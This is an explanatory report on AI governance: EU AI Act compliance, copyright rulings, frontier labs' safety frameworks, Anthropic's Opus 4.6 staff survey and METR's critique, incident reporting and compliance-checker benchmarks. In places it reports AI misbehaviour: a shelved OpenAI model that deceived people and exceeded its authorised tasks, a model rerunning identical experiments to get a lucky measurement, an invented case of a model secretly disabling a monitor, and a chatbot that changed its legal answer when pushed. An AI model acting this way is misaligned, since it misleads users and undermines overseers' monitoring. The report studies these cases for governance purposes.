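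In *Kadrey v. Meta*, court records showed that an engineer had written in an internal message that downloading pirated books from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". Meta had tried to license books and found it difficult. After staff raised the matter with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, the company decided to use LibGen, a source of such books. The people closest to the work therefore recognised the legal question, but someone more senior made the decision.

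Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta on the training. He stressed that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, and that companies in Meta's position would often need permission. He also criticised Alsup for giving too little weight to the harm that AI-written books could do to the market for human-written ones. Two federal judges disagreed on this in 2025, so an engineer in 2023 could not have looked up the answer. Meta made its decision under an unclear rule and was willing to take the risk.

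### Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion 2.0, which turns written descriptions into images, came out in November 2022 (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*). Stability AI later removed it and version 2.1 from Hugging Face. According to a message quoted by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the company did so to tidy up its range of models and to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" that it expected under the AI Act in 2026.

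The message doesn't name the requirements. If the company meant the documentation duties for general-purpose models, it had more time than the message suggests. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's guidelines also make allowances for older models whose providers can no longer retrieve all the information about the training data.

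The date fits the duty to mark AI-generated images much better, because that duty began in August 2026. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the duty applies to providers of AI systems, and according to the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Stability AI could therefore have argued that companies building apps from the model had to add the marks. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on transparency were still a draft when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, so the company had little official help in judging this argument.

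A company that understood the Act perfectly and was sure the duty applied could have made the same decision. It could have kept the models online by adding a marking tool, but adding and maintaining one costs money, which may not be worth spending on an old model that newer versions have replaced.

Stability AI might have retired the models even without the AI Act. Comparing them with the company's other image generators is one way to find out. If it kept generators of a similar age that were subject to the same rules, a wish to simplify its product range is a better explanation than the law. If it withdrew all of them, the law probably mattered more. Emails from before the decision would be better evidence, but none are public.

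The withdrawal also affected students and researchers. In *Repository Not Found for url*, a post on a forum for students of AI, a user reports that a course exercise that generated pictures of fruit with the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had stopped working. People who wanted to reproduce research done with the models also got error pages.

Stability AI withdrew Stable Diffusion 2.1, but copies are still available. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes one that someone other than Stability AI uploaded, which users can download after agreeing to share their contact details. The withdrawal may have reduced Stability AI's own legal exposure, if that was the purpose, but it did not stop people from generating unmarked images with the model.

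### Meta's models and the EU

In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train models on data from European users. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the decision as an example of the burden that companies face in a policy environment shaped by the AI Act.

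An unclear rule was a plausible explanation for withholding the models at the time. A month earlier, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked Meta to delay training on European users' public posts, and Meta had agreed. European authorities had not yet published a common position on legitimate interest as a legal basis for training.

Yet Meta told Axios that it planned to release them in the United Kingdom, where data protection law is nearly identical. The way regulators applied the law might explain this difference, but its wording cannot. Meta also had a reason to draw attention to the drawbacks of EU rules. In September 2024 it joined other companies in an open letter calling for more consistent decisions on data and AI in Europe.

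Meta carried out its plan that month. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models gave people living in the EU and companies based there rights to the text-only versions but not the multimodal ones. People in the EU could still use products that contained the multimodal models.

The legal position then became clearer. The European Data Protection Board issued its opinion on AI models in December 2024, and in April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts after all. In May, a court in Cologne refused to stop it. But the licence for Llama 4, released in April, again excluded developers in the EU.

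By spring 2025 Meta was thus confident enough to train on European data but still withheld its models from European developers. This weakens the explanation it gave in 2024 but doesn't refute it. Meta may have prepared the licence before it settled its training plans, or it may have worried about the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start that August. But those duties generally wouldn't have applied to a model released in April until August 2027. Meta employs many lawyers who could have pointed this out, so ignorance of a clear rule is the least likely of the four causes.

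### Lack of knowledge or lack of incentives?

Some researchers want to improve decisions about releasing products by teaching practitioners more. Others think that practitioners know enough but that companies reward them for the wrong things. Wang and Groth lean towards the second view. They conclude that compliance and engineering follow "different incentives and timelines", and participants told them that work on data quality rarely counted in performance reviews.

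The review by Deng and colleagues contains evidence for both views. More than 120 of its 161 papers report that practitioners lack expertise in responsible AI, and more than 120 report that companies give this work low priority. If "more than 120" means at least 121, the smallest possible overlap is:

121 + 121 − 161 = 81

At least half of the papers therefore report both problems. This shows that the two often occur together, but not which of them leads to bad launch decisions. A paper can also report both problems without examining any launches.

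Low priority and missing knowledge can also cause each other. Deng and colleagues describe senior managers who hire for product development and leave responsible AI teams short of staff, so those teams have little time for training. An engineer who can't explain the consequences of a violation will then find it hard to persuade a manager to delay a launch. Practitioners in several of the papers used the risk of regulation to win support for their work, which they could do only because they knew something about the law.

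This research also mostly leaves out the people who make launch decisions. Deng and colleagues say studies concentrate on engineers, responsible AI specialists and user researchers, and call for more work with executives, lawyers and procurement staff. An engineer may sincerely report that a manager ignored the law, when in fact the manager didn't know about it.

Lawsuits and interviews may also make overruled warnings look more common than they are, because ignorance of a rule leaves less evidence. A compliance officer who is overruled leaves emails that a court may later read, while a team that has never heard of a rule writes nothing about it.

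Knowledge and incentives can be hard to separate. A data analyst at a transport company told Wang and Groth that a big GDPR fine would probably bankrupt the firm, "so we are extra careful". The GDPR requires fines to be proportionate, so an ordinary mistake is unlikely to lead to such a fine. The analyst's incentive to be careful may therefore rest on a mistaken belief, and correcting that belief could make the company less careful. Fear of a fine didn't prevent every mistake, since this is the company where the data and legal teams each left a review to the other.

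### Studies that could separate the two

An experiment could vary knowledge and pressure independently. Researchers would ask practitioners whether to launch, limit or withhold an invented product. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive a correct one-page explanation of the relevant rule, and the others a page on an unrelated subject. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would read that a delay would lose the company an important customer. Some of the products should be lawful, so that the study also measures excessive caution.

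Suppose the explanation reduces unlawful launches from 50% to 20% when there is no pressure, but only from 60% to 55% under pressure. Training would then help mainly in companies that give people time to act on it. If the explanation reduced unlawful launches by 30 percentage points in both situations, training would be worthwhile even in a hurried company.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ = 50% to p₂ = 35%, each of the two groups needs about:

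n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 = 167 people

That makes 334 in total, compared with an average of 201 in the surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Testing whether pressure changes the explanation's effect by 15 points would take about four times as many participants. Participants would also know that no real customer was waiting, so the experiment might underestimate the effect of pressure.

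The AI Act gives researchers a chance to study real decisions. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini explains. If providers improved their documentation soon after August 2026, stronger incentives would be a likely reason, because the duties had not changed. Models from before August 2025 could serve as a comparison group, since their providers have another year to comply. Some providers may also have learned about the duties from news about fines, so researchers would need to test providers' knowledge before and after August 2026.

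The data that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected are not enough for this because they cover only the first weeks of enforcement and include only the September 2026 version of each model card. Hugging Face keeps the history of most cards, so researchers could still see what a provider had written before the AI Office could impose a fine.

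## Applying safety frameworks at frontier AI companies

Most companies keep their launch decisions private, but the developers of the most capable AI models publish part of their reasoning. Their safety frameworks commit them to testing for dangerous capabilities, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest of these developers to follow their frameworks. Outsiders can therefore trace some decisions from the written rule to the launch. In one case, they can also see that a company's staff interpreted the rule in different ways.

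### From a threshold to a release

A framework starts with a plausible way an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company sets a capability threshold by describing how capable a model would have to be for this to become a serious danger. Staff test each new model, and someone senior judges whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must add safeguards that protect the model's weights from theft or stop users from getting dangerous help.

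The wording of a threshold leaves room for disagreement. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in METR's December 2025 comparison, rates a model's chemical and biological weapons risk "medium" if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known weapon, and "high" if it gives an expert "a meaningful uplift" with a new one. Two testers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help was meaningful, and neither would be wrong, because the rule is unclear.

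OpenAI's threshold depends on how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021. A tester who instead compared a new model with last year's might find little extra help and wrongly conclude that the new model was below the threshold.

Tests are better at showing that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model that fails tasks an entry-level researcher finds easy can't replace that researcher, but a model that passes them still might not be able to, because the tasks cover only part of the job. Google deals with this uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below the real one. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached an alert threshold for weapons-related help in August 2025, and Google treated this as a reason for precautions without concluding that the model had reached the real threshold.

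California's SB 53 makes much of this procedure a legal duty. A large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses thresholds, how it chooses safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so it can lawfully replace a promised test but can't skip one without changing the framework.

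A company's best-known safety framework may not be the one that legally binds it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states in a footnote that the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Someone who finds that Anthropic broke a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore has to check whether the relevant compliance framework contains the same promise before concluding that the company broke the law.

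### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, another team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision.

A model would cross one of the thresholds Anthropic considered if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic worries about this because AI models that do AI research could speed up progress until the company can no longer assess the risks in time. It had several automated tests for ruling out this ability, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they could no longer rule it out.

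| Test | Result for Opus 4.6 | Level set by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 190 times faster; 427 times with experimental tools | 300 times, equal to about 40 hours of expert work |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.61 | 0.60; only a lower score would rule the ability out |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | Passed 66% of the complex checks | 90%, equal to about 40 hours of expert work |

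The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). Anthropic told them to answer yes only if they thought this was more than 50% likely.

Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely with such improvements, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five who didn't say it was unlikely had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card then gives the result as 0 of 16.

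If this account is right, several technical employees of a leading AI company misapplied a threshold from its own framework when they first read the question. The question was hard because it combined a job level, a deadline, an assumption about tools and a probability. Anthropic followed up only with people who had seen a higher risk, not with the other 11, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. One of those 11 might have answered "unlikely" while picturing a senior researcher, and could have changed that answer to yes if questioned.

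Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would suggest that a model was above the threshold. It expected such a model to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all of the company's research areas, but it's unclear whether five out of 16 would have counted as many.

The answer had a limited effect on the safeguards because Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6 the security measures required for a model above the threshold. The only other requirement was a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic described its finding as a "gray zone" but still prepared a report on sabotage risk, which it published on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

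### METR's objections and Anthropic's replies

The February risk report gave only the survey's final result, that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR then reviewed that part of the report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which was public.

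METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists these problems:

| Problem | How it could hide a risk | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", meaning below 50% | Someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw none gave the same answer | Significant |
| People judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Staff may not know what the model could do with better tools | Significant |
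| The argument considered only full automation | AI could carry out all the experiments while people merely choose the direction, and progress could still speed up enormously | Significant |
| AI research stood in for every other field | A model might automate some other dangerous field first | Significant |
| The survey's title and headings hinted at the expected answer | One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" | Minor |
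| Anthropic followed up only with the five who saw more risk | They may have felt pressure to change their answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Chance has a large influence | Minor |

METR had its own evidence on the second problem. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

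METR also found that the published result was wrong. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different". The original review treated the error as a significant issue (METR, 2026). An accurate report would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

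METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, so it left both points out of an updated review, which it published alongside the original in May. The terms of the pilot allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from either version.

Despite its objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had considered only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

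Summaries like this one can have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. METR didn't suggest that Anthropic had broken this rule, and one miscounted answer may well be immaterial. Still, researchers who condense a survey into one line of a public report should know about the rule.

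### What 16 answers can show

Suppose that all 16 people had answered independently and none had said yes. The 95% upper bound is the largest share u of similar staff who could hold the opposite view while still leaving a 5% chance of drawing 16 people without it:

(1 − u)¹⁶ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17

Up to about 17% of such staff could therefore believe that the model meets the threshold. With only 15 clear answers, this upper bound rises to 18%. Lowering it to 1% would require about 300 people, all answering no. Counting the five original positive answers gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 56%.

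Even these figures are too favourable. The 16 participants were not a random sample, and colleagues who use the same model and discuss it with each other don't form independent opinions. More importantly, the calculation is about what staff believe, which may differ from what the model can do. If every participant had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, all 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

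METR recommended letting people enter any percentage, or at least offering an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%. It also asked for more participants, neutral wording and details of how long each person had used the model. A company could get stronger evidence by giving the model and a newly hired researcher the same month of work and having experts grade the results without knowing whose they were.

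### How Anthropic judged later models

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and surveyed 18 staff about it. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic didn't contact anyone to clarify their answers, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

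These answers look much like the first answers about Opus 4.6. Five of 16 people thought then that replacement was possible or likely, and five of 18 now gave it at least an even chance. Yet Mythos Preview sped up the low-level code by a factor of 399 with the standard tools, compared with 190 for Opus 4.6, and passed 77% of the complex compiler checks. The company can't learn much about how close either model is to the threshold from a survey that gives similar results for two such different models. The comparison is rough, because four of the five people in the newer survey put the chance at exactly 50%, while the earlier question was about a chance above 50%.

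By April the threshold had also changed. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition partly meets METR's objection about full automation. The first is much harder to satisfy than the old threshold. An employee who remembers the February wording could now wrongly conclude that a model has reached the threshold because it can do an entry-level job.

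Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold, mainly because of the Responsible Scaling Officer's own impression, formed by talking to staff and watching how they worked. The survey was only supporting evidence this time. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this impression. It published some of the model's failures as illustrations. In one, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

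Anthropic staff also reported large productivity gains from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that almost nothing is public about how the company collected those reports. Doubling each person's output would not by itself reach the threshold, because Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of research progress would take far more than twice the effort.

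In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not surpass the company's most capable one. Anthropic published another risk report in August. According to an article on Webull, the company found that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic's August rating for automated research was "low", which it held with less conviction than before, according to rud.is (2026). It is hard to tell whether the rating had changed, because the February report gave "very low" as its overall rating but used "low" elsewhere in the same section. The definitions had also changed, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document. Comparing two of these ratings therefore requires comparing their definitions first.

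### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

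Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 was capable enough to need more safeguards, whereas OpenAI assessed whether GPT-6.1 behaved well enough to release. A model can behave too badly to release without being more capable than its predecessor. An employee who thinks of a safety framework only as a list of capability thresholds may therefore report that a model has passed when it has serious problems.

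OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is better evidence that a safety standard influenced a decision than any statement of principle. But the public account doesn't include test scores or show whether the company had set the passing level beforehand. If it had, the staff applied a rule; otherwise, senior people made a judgement after seeing the results, much as Anthropic's did. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and checking for consistency would require both models' results on the same tests.

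### Reporting incidents

Developers' duties continue after a release. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers. If an engineer in New York recognises an incident at 5 p.m. on a Friday and waits until Tuesday's team meeting to raise it, the company will already have missed the deadline.

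Researchers are often the first to see a possible incident. According to rud.is, an automated system at Anthropic searches records of what AI agents have done and passes about 50 a week to researchers for manual review. The system doesn't cover all use of agents. A researcher who classes a flagged record as an ordinary bug may have made a legal decision without realizing it.

California defines "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the term's everyday meaning. The situations below are invented, though the last resembles a lapse Anthropic disclosed in August.

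| Situation | Is it a critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody gets hurt | Probably not, because the definition requires death or injury |
| A model switches off a monitor in a test designed to tempt it | No, because the definition excludes behaviour in such tests |
| A model secretly switches off a monitor during ordinary coding work | Yes, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
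| A company runs a model without the biological safeguards it promised, and finds no misuse | Probably not, but the company may have broken its duty to follow its framework |

Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem in the August case and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. An engineer who learns that such a lapse isn't a reportable incident could wrongly conclude that it has no legal significance.

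### Protection for staff who raise concerns

SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Their company may not punish them for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

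These protections cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the testing team clearly qualifies, but an infrastructure engineer who notices that the team skipped a promised test may not. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of a statute, and skipping a test promised in the company's legally required framework could be such a breach. The engineer would have less protection if the promise appeared only in a voluntary policy.

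The EU AI Act extends existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee who moves from a company's San Francisco office to its Dublin office will have different rights and authorities to contact.

California requires developers to tell the employees covered by SB 53 about their rights. A company can find out whether its notice worked by giving staff the four situations in the table and asking them what they would report, to whom and by when. The company should also ask people outside the safety team, who may be the first to see that a monitor has stopped working.

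## Training, guidance and tools for practitioners

A company whose staff can't recognise a reportable incident can send them on courses, give them written guidance or an online tool, or have engineers and lawyers work through the law together. Researchers have studied all of these approaches but have seldom measured whether people make better legal decisions afterwards.

### The AI literacy duty

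Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to address their staff's understanding of AI since February 2025. It applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, so it covers a shop with a support chatbot as well as the maker of a hiring tool. The original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required companies to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them.

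*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. A company therefore doesn't break Article 4 just because its engineers fail a quiz on the Act, though it probably does if it makes no effort to teach them.

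The Commission had proposed removing companies' direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A manager who cancelled the company's training after reading about the proposal is mistaken about a clear rule.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition mentions rights and obligations under the Act but no other law, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A company could probably meet the AI literacy duty even if its engineers did not know about purpose limitation in data protection law or disparate impact in discrimination law.

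Regulators published most of their guidance before the amendment. The amendment weakened the duty, so measures that satisfied the old version should normally satisfy the new one. *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies need no formal training programme, outside certificate or AI officer. It recommends keeping good records of what they do, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, adds that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough.

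The Commission also keeps a public collection of more than 40 examples, including workshops and peer learning, but copying one does not automatically count as compliance, according to its *AI talent, skills and literacy*. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty. They may accept an attendance list, though it can't show whether attendees could apply a rule to a real case.

### Four remedies compared

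| Remedy | Best evidence so far | Did researchers measure correct decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Courses and learning on the job | Students who had attended a compliance lecture caught only 3 of 15 non-compliant requirements | Yes, but without an untrained group for comparison |
| Definitions and worked examples in a questionnaire | Users of the Siemens tool opened them more often than links to the law | No |
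| Compliance checkers | A decision tree raised correct answers from 21 to 23 out of 32 | Yes, but everyone used the tree second |
| Joint work on the legal text | Staff at a startup planned how to meet 14 requirements and came to see more value in them | No |

None of these results shows that a remedy caused better decisions. That would take controlled experiments, which are very rare in this field.

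Courses are the most widely recommended form of support. Deng and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers that want universities to teach responsible AI, and about as many that want companies to train their staff. Most of these papers propose training without testing it. Other papers recommend mentoring and groups in which colleagues learn from each other's cases. A lecture can teach engineers that a new purpose needs a legal check, but a mentor who reads their code can also point out when the purpose has changed. Mentoring may therefore do more to help engineers apply the rules, though nobody has compared it with courses.

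Legal staff need training as well as engineers. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, technical staff had no training in explaining test results to compliance officers, and people with a legal background struggled to turn policies into instructions for engineers. Courses also need updating for generative AI. A team can compare selection rates for a hiring model, but practitioners in recent studies found it hard to define "fair output" for a chatbot that can write almost anything.

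Definitions and examples reach people while they are making a decision, but they go out of date. "Safety component" was one of the terms that confused users of the Siemens tool, and the July 2026 amendment changed its definition. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would usually fall outside the new definition, but an engineer relying on a 2025 example might still classify it as high-risk.

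### What compliance checkers cover

A compliance checker is a questionnaire or program that tells users which legal duties apply to their system. In September 2025, Tao and colleagues found 45 checkers for the AI Act and chose 12 that were public, popular and based on the final text. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed a model's documentation or test results. The most visited checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

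The researchers selected 18 articles of the Act and recorded which ones each tool dealt with.

| Subject (article) | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (5), high-risk classification (6) | 10 each |
| Transparency duties (50), general-purpose models with systemic risk (51) | 9 each |
| Duties for general-purpose models (53) | 7 |
| AI literacy (4), duties of high-risk providers (16), extra duties for systemic risk (55) | 6 each |
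| Risk management (9), data governance (10), technical documentation (11), information for deployers (13), human oversight (14), deployers' duties (26) | 5 each |
| Record-keeping (12), accuracy and cybersecurity (15) | 4 each |
| Fundamental rights assessments (27), registration (49) | 3 each |

Most tools help users find a system's risk class, but fewer help with the work that follows. Six of the questionnaires choose each question based on earlier answers, and none of the six covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. This is partly because a few multiple-choice questions can't establish whether a company's training data are good enough. A team that stops after the questionnaire may know that its hiring tool is high-risk without knowing that it has to keep logs.

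Tao and colleagues do not say how often the tools are right about the law. They did not set a definitive correct answer for every report, because the answer often depends on detailed facts and exceptions. They did find individual errors, which show how a checker can mislead a careful user.

One questionnaire listed "real-time biometric identification" among the banned practices, and anyone who selected it got the result "prohibited". The Act bans such identification only in public places for law enforcement. A supermarket that scans faces at the door for known shoplifters is outside that ban, although its system would probably be high-risk and the GDPR restricts it heavily. To avoid the "prohibited" result, the supermarket's engineer would have had to answer inaccurately that none of the listed practices applied. Another questionnaire avoided this problem by including "for law enforcement"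 in the question.

None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. If an engineer misunderstands a term, the mistake ends up in a professional-looking report. One questionnaire also had a yes-or-no question with a double negative, so even a user who knew the law could tick the wrong box.

One of the chatbots, a custom version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when the chatbot ran on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but the chatbot might also change a correct answer if a product manager who wanted a lower risk class objected to it.

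### What the reports tell users

Tao and colleagues also entered six invented systems into the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The systems included a CV-screening tool, an online shop's chatbot and a spam filter. The shortest reports averaged 46 words and the longest 1,023. Only four of the eight questionnaires specified whether the user was a provider or a deployer, so users of the other four could get a list of duties that applied to someone else.

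On average, 65% of the sentences in a checker's report contained a word such as "may" or "likely", rising to 83% for the European Commission's checker. Some caution is right, because a questionnaire rarely collects every relevant fact. A more useful report would name the missing fact and explain how it would change the result, for example: "This tool is high-risk if recruiters use it to rank applicants. You did not tell us whether they do."

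The reports contained 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", but only 52 of these described a step that the user could take. Most of the others stated a duty. A developer who reads "you must follow Article 50" learns which rule applies, but still has to work out what to put on the screen.

Tao and colleagues advise companies to use checkers for a first orientation and never as evidence of compliance. The checkers' providers may have corrected some errors since the inspection, and they need to add the July 2026 changes. To test a checker before relying on it, a team can enter a system whose class its lawyer has confirmed, then change one fact, such as who uses the system, and see whether the result changes as it should.

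### Testing whether language models can judge compliance

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that checking one AI system against the Act may take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. A chatbot answers in seconds, so companies have good reason to find out how accurate its answers are.

AIReg-Bench consists of 120 invented excerpts from the technical documentation of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. A language model wrote them, with instructions to make about a third compliant and to make each of the others breach a particular article. Three law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers then scored each excerpt from 1, a very low probability of compliance, to 5, a very high one. Ten models were given the text of the relevant article and scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each score with the median of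 the three human scores.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their version penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E), where w = (a − b)² / 16

Here a and b are the two scores, O is the share of excerpts that received that pair of scores, and E is the share expected by chance. A one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/16, and a four-point disagreement has a weight of 1.

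| Model | Kappa | Average difference from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the human median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This is a good result, but kappa penalizes a one-point error only slightly, even where the error matters to a company. If the lawyers give a hiring tool 2, meaning it probably breaks the rule, and the model gives it 3, the team may launch it without asking anyone.

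The weakest model, o3 mini, was too lenient. It scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the lawyers did and only 2% lower. Prompting GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its leniency but made its scores worse on the other measures. Users therefore can't rely on a stricter prompt to correct the problem.

The human scores were uncertain too. In the decision-tree experiment, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.651, just below the level needed for even tentative conclusions. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s, so a model that gave it a 1 would have been marked badly wrong even though it agreed with one of the three experts. Two of the six annotators caused much of the disagreement, because one was consistently strict and the other lenient.

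The ten models date from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much more capable and may well make fewer mistakes. The benchmark also reflects the law as of September 2025, before the amendment moved the rules on using sensitive data for bias testing from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

The benchmark does not test whether models can answer practitioners' most common question, which is whether the Act applies to them at all. Every system in the benchmark was already high-risk, and the models received a tidy description of each one. But an engineer who asks a chatbot "Can we use support messages to improve our model?" may leave out that the model chooses adverts. It is safer to paste in the system's written purpose, its data sources and the current legal text, and to ask which missing facts could change the answer.

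### Turning the Act into tasks at a startup

In *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), practitioners at a startup worked on the law together. Jarvers was both a researcher and the startup's AI governance officer. The company makes training and support software for industry, and about ten people worked in development and related roles. None of its products were high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case that changed.

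Jarvers had already consulted legal scholars about unclear passages. He and the chief technology officer reduced Articles 9 to 15, Article 50, Article 72 and Annex IV to 14 requirements that concerned the developers' own work. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes. In small groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement, what the product needed and what they could do next. They then charted their ideas by effort and impact. The researchers and the technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, with tasks in the team's usual work software.

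| Requirement | Staff's view | First task |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of what the system does | It would help them find the causes of errors | Install Langfuse, an open-source monitoring tool |
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | The product already did this | Check and record the existing notices |
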